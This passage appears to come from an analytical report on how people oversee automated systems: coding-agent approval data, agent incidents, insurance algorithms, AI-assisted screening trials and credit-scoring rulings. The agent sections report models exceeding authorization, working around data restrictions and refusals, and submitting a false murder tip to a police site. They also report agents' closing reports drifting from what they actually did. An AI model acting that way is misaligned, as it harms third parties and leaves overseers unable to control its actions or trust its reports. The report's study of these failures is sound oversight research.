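*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested the effect of leaving fewer choices to the agent. An agent analysed whether an exposure causes disease, with the exposure described either in a way that fitted what the model already expected or in a way that did not. The rates at which it reached a given conclusion under the two descriptions differed by 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 72 points when the researchers specified that they wanted the exposure's total effect, and to 54 when they also pointed out which measurements came after the exposure. Adjusting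 for those measurements can hide part of the effect. More than half of the gap remained, so a precise question reduces the agent's influence but does not remove it. The cooperative's board could likewise have said, before anyone opened the data, whether it cared about yield or cost and about the average farm or the total crop.

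## Usage records and interviews on supervising agents

Researchers invented the tasks in these experiments, and the participants had little to lose by making a mistake. People who supervise agents at work have real projects and deadlines. The most detailed records of their behaviour come from Anthropic, which can see what users of Claude Code approve, refuse and interrupt. Interviews and surveys supply some of the reasons for this behaviour.

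### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's August 2026 article announcing automated checking as the default reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Many users also limit how many prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without asking. The article reports that 5% have a rule allowing any command and another 43% have one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive, but it doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

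An approval rate can't show whether users click through prompts by reflex, although Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many do, and may be right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. One user refuses all ten, plus 20 harmless requests that seem unnecessary. Another refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all ten harmful ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but their catch rates are 100% and zero. A third user who refused only the harmful requests would approve 99% and, judged by approval rate, look less attentive than either.

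Most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's automated checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and the company counted those blocks as false alarms. Anthropic reported an earlier approval rate of 93% in the same article. The rise to 97% could mean that users have become less careful, or that newer models propose fewer unwanted actions.

Users are much more critical of plans than of commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This makes it less likely that they approve commands out of general trust in the agent.

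The contrast doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, though. A plan covers many actions, so it gives people more to object to. If a user would object to 3% of single actions, and the objections were independent, a plan of 16 actions would contain at least one objectionable action 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶). People may also reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, and changing course is easier before the work has begun.

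Users can judge the whole task better from a plan than from a single command, and they do most of their deciding at the planning stage. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions, using a model to list the decisions in each transcript and who made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

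This division leaves people in charge only if the execution decisions are as minor as they sound. A plan for the farming cooperative might include the step "estimate the effect on productivity" and let the agent decide how to weight the farms.

### Serious harm under manual approval

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions. Its safety system flagged some sessions in May and June 2026, and a model graded those from users who had agreed to share their data. One scale measured the severity of harm from 0 to 10, with 7 representing damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Another measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

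Anthropic found that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checking. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level the company tested.

However, users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Anthropic still advises users to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who follow this advice will do their most dangerous work under manual approval, so those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of checking worked equally well.

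Looking only at flagged sessions can also make harm rates appear different when they are the same. Suppose the manual and automatic groups are equally large and each contains six harmful sessions. If the safety system flags 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all twelve harmful sessions, the harm rates among flagged sessions are 6% and 2.4%. The article does not give the number of flagged sessions or explain what triggered a flag.

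A person may not have seen some of the harmful commands in the manual sessions, because broad standing rules let commands run without a prompt in manual mode. Automatic mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so the rules, rather than careless approvals, could explain part of the gap between the two modes.

The grading also adds some uncertainty, because the article reports no comparison with human graders and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence that the checker stops more dangerous commands than people do, since both judged the same commands. The flagged sessions mainly show that serious, unrequested harm occurs in real work under manual approval.

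Neither comparison involved people known to review carefully. Anthropic has written that switching to the checker is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### How supervision changes with experience

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

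Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing their method of oversight, from approving every action to watching for trouble. A driving instructor might similarly stop commenting on every gear change but keep a foot near the brake.

The same figures can also support a more worrying interpretation, because the share of sessions without any approval doubled while interruptions rose by only four per hundred turns. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the result by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

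The extra interruptions may not make up for the refusals that users give up. If a turn produces five prompts and a user has an independent 3% chance of refusing each one, the user refuses at least one prompt in about 14% of turns. If the study did not count refusals as interruptions, someone who switched from answering prompts to watching the agent could intervene less overall and still appear to intervene more.

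Users also often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stopped the agent to correct it or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases. They stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had received enough help to continue alone in 7%.

Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time it was published in February must have averaged about five a day.

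The study does not measure whether people interrupt when something is actually going wrong, which we would need to know to choose between the two interpretations. Interrupting at the right time is difficult. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so an agent can often finish before anyone reacts. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch a turn that long from start to finish.

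People can intervene less often without getting worse results. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The study also examined agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. On the simplest tasks, 87% of actions showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People therefore seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks, which are likely to involve the longest chains of actions.

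Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking questions. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asks more often than people interrupt it. These questions are useful, but the person then depends on the agent to recognize its own uncertainty, and Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

### What developers say they do

Developers' own accounts show a similar mixture of care and shortcuts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others. The 107 who answered the questions about supervision could choose several methods:

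| Reported method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt or redirect the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result when it finishes | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |

The first three correspond to three of the four kinds of oversight work that Dhanorkar and colleagues identified. The developers they interviewed put much of their effort into the fourth, drafting a plan with the agent, in which they broke large tasks into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent in real time, perhaps because the pieces were so small. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so the difference from the later survey could reflect either newer agents or different workplaces.

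Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time. They were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the true level of care is probably lower. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, described testing the result and releasing it without reading anything.

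In the survey, 76.6% of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The extra scrutiny is sensible for actions that are dangerous in themselves, but it would not help the loan clerk, whose problem began with a harmless-looking label.

When the work is finished, developers often review something easier than the work itself. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four such shortcuts:

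- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did
- treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct
- glancing over the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd
- trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works". Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched. Comparing answers this way helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

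The researchers defend these shortcuts as necessary because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is fair, but each shortcut depends on an assumption that can be wrong. For instance, the defective gym program passed its supplied tests.

The assumption about plans also looks weak. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with logs of the agents' actions in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. A low share is partly to be expected, because a useful summary leaves most actions out, and sessions with a log averaged 65 actions while a report made about four claims.

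More importantly, reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction than in other sessions, so readers couldn't use a report's level of detail to spot those sessions. And the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A developer who checks the report against the plan may therefore be reassured when there is most reason to worry. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it can't show how misleading any particular report was.

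Refusing a step doesn't always prevent its intended result, because an agent may be able to reach it by other steps. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who had refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Those changes were within its permissions but outside the task. These are only two people's recollections, but they fit this general problem with step approval.

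### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in August 2026 that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the problem gets worse the longer people supervise agents.

Bainbridge's point was that operators lose skill as a machine takes over their work, and the argument extends this to people who supervise agents. Repeated approvals also dull their attention, and a capable agent fails too rarely to give them much practice at stepping in.

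Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may treat users' approvals as evidence of success when they train agents. If tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could reward agents for producing more of them, and people would then have even less reason to look closely.

The evidence for fatigue is fairly good, at least within one session, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. But unlike lost skill, attention may recover after a night's sleep.

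The evidence for lasting skill loss is weaker and mostly concerns people who use AI, not people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity, but this does not show that they became worse at spotting errors. The paper also relies on developers' accounts of their own experience and on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues (Passi co-wrote both papers). Those interviews recorded each person's habits at only one point in time, so they can show that developers take shortcuts but not that their abilities declined.

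Some evidence, however, suggests that people can improve with practice. The programmers who looked for silent defects did better in the second half of their session, after feedback on the first. Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorize as it works. This is a good reason to think that supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it.

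Skill seems to matter. In sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success in 15% of those with expert users and 4% of those with novices. The size of the difference is uncertain, because a model rated expertise partly by whether users corrected the agent. If supervising agents erodes users' expertise, troubled sessions could become much less likely to succeed.

The feedback loop is plausible but remains a hypothesis. Salerno and colleagues note that some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past decisions, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A system that learned from those approvals would show fewer permission requests to users who had already stopped reading them.

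A stronger test would follow the same developers for a year and occasionally plant errors in their agents' work. Half the developers would also regularly do similar work without an agent. If the other half caught fewer errors as the year went on, the case for lasting skill loss would be much stronger.

### Incidents during testing

Agents can also act outside the limits their supervisors intended. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that in one test Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its authorization on the live internet.

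In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in which models worked around restrictions on data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, a checkpoint that apparently depended on the model to stop itself.

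The best-documented case began on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

A spam filter stopped the AI model's false tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police said that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

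Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The model's assignment included opening a page, thinking of a task and filling in a form. On a shop's contact page, these steps might have wasted a few minutes of someone's time. Here they were dangerous because they combined an invented task with a real murder inquiry. A police control prevented harm, although the police did not know that an agent was involved. A prompt asking a person to approve "submit form" would have helped only if it had also shown where the form was going and that its contents were made up.

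## Trials and investigations in medicine

Medicine is one of the few fields in which researchers can follow a chain of automated steps through to what happened to the person affected. The evidence concerns two kinds of decision with different incentives. An insurer usually saves money when it denies a request for coverage. A hospital has much less to gain from missing a cancer, so its mistakes are more likely to come from habit or overload than from financial pressure.

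### A predicted length of stay

nH Predict is software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, manages such care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the US public insurance that mainly covers older people. UnitedHealth Group, whose plans use the service, bought naviHealth in 2020 and now faces a lawsuit over the software.

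In a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company describes how naviHealth reviews a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients receive daily nursing or therapy:

| Step | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate | The patient's likely length of stay is calculated from similar past cases | nH Predict |
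| 2. Schedule | The estimate helps to set a date for reviewing coverage | A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist |
| 3. Review | The facility's records lead to an extension or a referral | The coordinator, who may approve but not deny |
| 4. Decision | The case is judged against Medicare's criteria | A medical director, who is a licensed physician |

A patient whose coverage ends can appeal to an independent organization. UnitedHealth says that medical directors decide "without relying on nH Predict" and that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to schedule reviews.

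Even on this account, the estimate could affect the outcome, because the review date determines when a physician may be asked to end payment. Suppose physicians wrongly end coverage in 10% of reviews. A patient who faces three reviews would then have a 27% chance of a wrong denial, if the errors are independent. An estimate that is too short could therefore cause harm by making reviews earlier and more frequent, even if no physician sees the estimate.

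The plaintiffs describe a much more direct influence. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the prediction determined when payment stopped, that employees had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that the company disciplined and fired those who deviated. It also alleges that when patients and doctors asked to see the nH Predict reports, employees refused, saying the reports were proprietary.

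Much of this comes from an investigation by Ross and Herman, reporters at the medical news site STAT. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), they found that naviHealth first told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the prediction and later tightened this to 1%. On a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours, so case managers would have little room to use their formal power to extend a stay.

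The physicians at step four, who were supposed to provide an independent check, deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that patients needed more time, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. Ross and Herman documented a case in which a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate while asserting that a patient, Walter, no longer met Medicare's criteria. She was denied payment two days later. The case shows that the estimate entered a physician's reasoning at least once, but it can't establish a general practice, and Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth. In Marketplace's *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care?*, Ross says that patients were denied coverage "in concert with that projected length of stay".

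UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegations about the 1% target and the discipline. A company spokesperson said the tool is a guide for families and care providers and is "not used to make coverage determinations", according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. A naviHealth spokesperson likewise called the predictions "estimates only", according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. The same article reports that naviHealth's website promised insurers significant savings on "unnecessary care".

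The most widely repeated figure in the dispute, a 90% error rate, is weaker evidence than the reported target. The complaint bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and alleges even that share only "upon information and belief". A reversal rate is not an error rate, because it covers only the denials that were appealed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, reports that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

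Out of every 1,000 denials, about 120 were appealed and at least 96 were overturned. Nobody reconsidered the other 880, so even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some reversals may reflect new documents, so the rate is likely to be lower among all denials than among appealed ones. The complaint's claim that only 0.2% of patients appeal is also poorly supported, because the study cited for it covers plans sold on Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

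### What the court will decide

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth admits that it did not cover the services Lokken received after the denial, but does not admit that the denial was wrong.

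In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two contract claims that survived depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. A trial may therefore never establish whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation, but the court may have to rule on whether a physician has made a decision if an earlier step had in effect settled it.

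The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents, including records of nH Predict's development goals, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, the savings the company expected, and how the company evaluated and disciplined coordinators. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. The staff records are probably more useful than the code for judging human oversight, since they could show whether anyone enforced the 1% target.

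By early September 2026, no court had certified the case as a class action or ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request certification and set a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. These dates may slip, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. Potter notes that Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

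### Denials signed in batches

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a simpler chain used by the insurer Cigna, called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna listed the diagnoses it accepted as reasons for particular tests and treatments. When a bill arrived, software compared the procedure with the patient's diagnosis. Mismatches went to a company doctor, who could sign a batch of denials without opening any patient's file. The refusal was then sent to the patient or the treating doctor.

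Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures and uses simple sorting technology rather than AI. It also said that because the review happens after treatment, it doesn't deny anyone care.

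The last point is an important difference from nH Predict, where a patient may have to leave a facility when payment stops. But someone still has to pay the bill, and a patient who gets an unexpected bill may avoid the next test. Whether the software counts as AI matters little for oversight. The doctor's review was supposed to catch patients with a good reason for an unusual test, and that reason would normally be in the file. Even an experienced, well-meaning doctor can't find it in 1.2 seconds. According to Potter, Cigna is still fighting a lawsuit over the system in California.

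### Denial rates and rules for reviewers

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the staff of a US Senate subcommittee, examined the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The Minnesota court cites the report as finding that the company's denial rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

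The timing fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't show that the software caused the increase in denials, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. Some of the additional denials may have been correct. The report's figures concern requests for advance approval, whereas the coverage of Lokken's care ended during a stay. UnitedHealth says medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny advance requests. But it also says coordinators have not used the software for those requests since May 2023, which suggests they used it in the years when the denial rate rose.

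Federal rules that took effect in January 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient, including their medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer denies a request as not medically necessary, a physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review it. The following month, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued guidance that covers almost exactly the situation in the Lokken case. Insurers may use software to predict a patient's length of stay, but they can't end coverage based on the prediction alone.

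These rules would forbid a denial openly based on the predicted date. They are harder to enforce against a physician who looks at the file, feels bound by a target and writes down a medical reason. They also set no minimum time for a review.

Several states have added rules for the insurers they regulate. Since 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any denial based on medical necessity, and has barred insurers from using AI to replace that person's judgment. Texas prohibits automated systems from making such denials, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in 2026 comes closest to addressing deference, because it requires medical directors to exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. But federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage, so laws like these would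 have done little to help Lokken.

In January 2026, Medicare began testing automated review in a six-state program called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected services in traditional Medicare, including certain skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and knee operations. A licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. However, CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work, so the clinicians' employers, like private insurers, have a reason to favour denials. Whether the clinicians can resist this pressure will depend partly on how CMS measures quality, especially whether it checks for wrong denials that nobody appeals.

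### Warnings that doctors override

The best-documented failure of human review in clinical care is that clinicians dismiss automated warnings. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks it against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines, and may display a warning. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

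Frequent overrides would be alarming if most alerts were right. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined whether doctors' overrides were justified. Doctors had overridden 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts, and the researchers judged 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The proportion ranged from 92% for allergy warnings, many of which were apparently out of date or irrelevant, to 12% for warnings about doses for patients with poor kidney function.

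Doctors were often right to ignore the software, but they also dismissed many of the warnings that mattered. Neglecting warnings is different from obeying a machine, but it may have the same cause as the batch denials at Cigna. In both systems, the quickest response let the work continue. A doctor with a full waiting room can finish the prescription by dismissing the alert, and a Cigna doctor could finish the batch by accepting the denials. An organization could start to predict how its reviewers will fail by identifying which response takes the least effort.

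### Mammograms in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden shows that a process that combines automated steps with human readers can work well. Screening programs there normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI.

In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for higher-risk examinations the software also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists decided whether to recall each woman for further tests, so the software never cleared anyone by itself.

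Hernström and colleagues reported the detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues reported the trial's main outcome in *The Lancet* in 2026. This was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
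| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with only a small rise in recalls. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, so the detection figures alone could be misleading. Interval cancers are a better test of what screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading is no worse on this measure, within the 20% margin the researchers set in advance, but it does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

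Laboratory experiments had suggested that this design carried a serious risk, since radiologists tend to miss cancers that the software doesn't flag. In MASAI, most examinations were read by only one radiologist, who had already seen a reassuring score. Some radiologists may well have become less careful, but the interval cancers don't suggest that this outweighed the benefits.

The division of work probably helped, because the software directed the second reader to the examinations most likely to contain cancer instead of having two people read every examination equally closely. The trial can't separate this benefit from that of the marks on the images, because the AI group received both. It also tested one AI system in one country with mostly experienced radiologists, so a clinic with less experienced readers can't assume the same result.

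The trial's registered plan also gave the radiologists a default, which was to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A mistaken recall leads to further tests, which can be frightening but give doctors another chance to correct the mistake. With nH Predict, the patient may have gone home before anyone corrects a wrong estimate.

### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

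A chain of automated steps can perform well while the people in it slowly lose the ability to work without the software. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this loss of skill in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish clinics had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the live video during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and in the three months after.

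Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

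Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to depend on the highlights and looked less attentively without them. This is plausible, but the study was observational. It compared different patients in the two periods and had no comparison group of clinics that went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed during the winter of 2021–22 could also have affected the detection rate.

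Workload is the most specific alternative explanation. The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Doctors examining many more patients may have hurried or tired. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, which is also below the original 28.4%. If dependence on the software had been the only problem, the rate with AI should have stayed at least as high as before. The lower figure suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well.

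The study therefore suggests that skill loss is a serious possibility but doesn't prove it, and three months is too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade. MASAI can't resolve these questions because it measured how well radiologists worked with the software, not how they would have done if it had failed.

### Feedback, time and freedom to disagree

The Swedish researchers followed the women who had not been recalled, so the missed cancers eventually appeared in the results. A coverage chain has no such follow-up. An insurer sees the cost of every stay it approves but learns of a wrong denial only if the patient appeals, and most do not. Managers who adjust such a system to the results they can see will tend to make it stricter, even without bad intent. The Senate staff's figures can't show whether this happened at UnitedHealthcare, because a denial rate counts right and wrong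 denials together.

The MASAI trial saved time by removing the second reading from most examinations, but a radiologist still looked at every image. Cigna saved time by letting doctors sign denials without looking at the file. The public filings on nH Predict list about 122 medical directors but don't include how many minutes each spends on a case.

A Swedish radiologist could recall a woman with a low score and, with rare exceptions, clear one with a high score. If the reports about naviHealth's target are correct, a coordinator risked discipline for extending a stay beyond the predicted date, whatever the patient's condition. UnitedHealth denies this, and its staff records should help settle the question.

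These comparisons cover only a few chains, which also differ in their incentives, so they can't show how much each difference contributed. An insurer could learn more by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

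## Court rulings and rules on credit decisions

In the insurance disputes, one company ran most of the steps. A refusal of credit often involves several companies, and each can say that another made the decision. Courts have therefore had to rule on which step counts as the decision.

### From an unpaid bill to a refusal

A typical credit decision begins with a data supplier, such as a phone company that reports an unpaid bill. A scoring agency combines many such records into a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. The lender compares the score with a cut-off, and a clerk sends the answer.

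| Who | What they contribute | What they usually can't tell the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | A record, such as an unpaid bill | How much the record counts |
| Scoring agency | A probability of repayment | Which cut-off the lender applies |
| Lender | The cut-off | How the agency calculated the score |
| Clerk | The letter, and sometimes an exception | How the agency calculated the score, or why the cut-off is where it is |

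Suppose a credit agency estimates that an applicant has an 89% chance of repaying a loan, and the lender has chosen to refuse anyone below 90%. If a phone company wrongly reported a bill as unpaid, and that lowered the estimate by two percentage points, the phone company caused the refusal without knowing about the loan.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

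Companies can use the word "solely" to argue that the rule does not cover them. A lender can say that a person made the decision because a clerk signs each refusal, and an agency that only supplies scores can say that it does not make decisions.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made that second claim in a case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, sets out the facts. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

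The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. On 7 December 2023 the CJEU answered that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, automated processing alone produces it, and it affects the person significantly. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases".

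This reasoning makes the bank clerk much less important. If the score counts as the decision, the question is whether a person took part in producing it, and the clerk's later signature can't change the answer.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank might owe her an explanation but generally wouldn't have the information to give one, so OQ could be left not knowing why her score was low even if both companies obeyed the law.

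The ruling doesn't define how much reliance is "strong". According to a 2023 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, the CJEU took its account of how banks use scores from the Wiesbaden court. Another agency could therefore argue that its customers use scores differently.

An informative test of such an argument would be to give staff the same files with different scores and count how often their decisions changed. Refusal rates alone would not settle it, because staff who read every file would also often agree with an accurate score.

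It is also unclear how far back in the process this reasoning applies. A credit score summarises a person's finances and may nearly determine the outcome, but a single record or label usually has much less influence. The label "irregular" in the hypothetical loan application would probably not count as a decision, even though it led to the refusal.

### What a company has to explain

In the next important case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The agency's only explanation was that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also indicated that her credit was very good.

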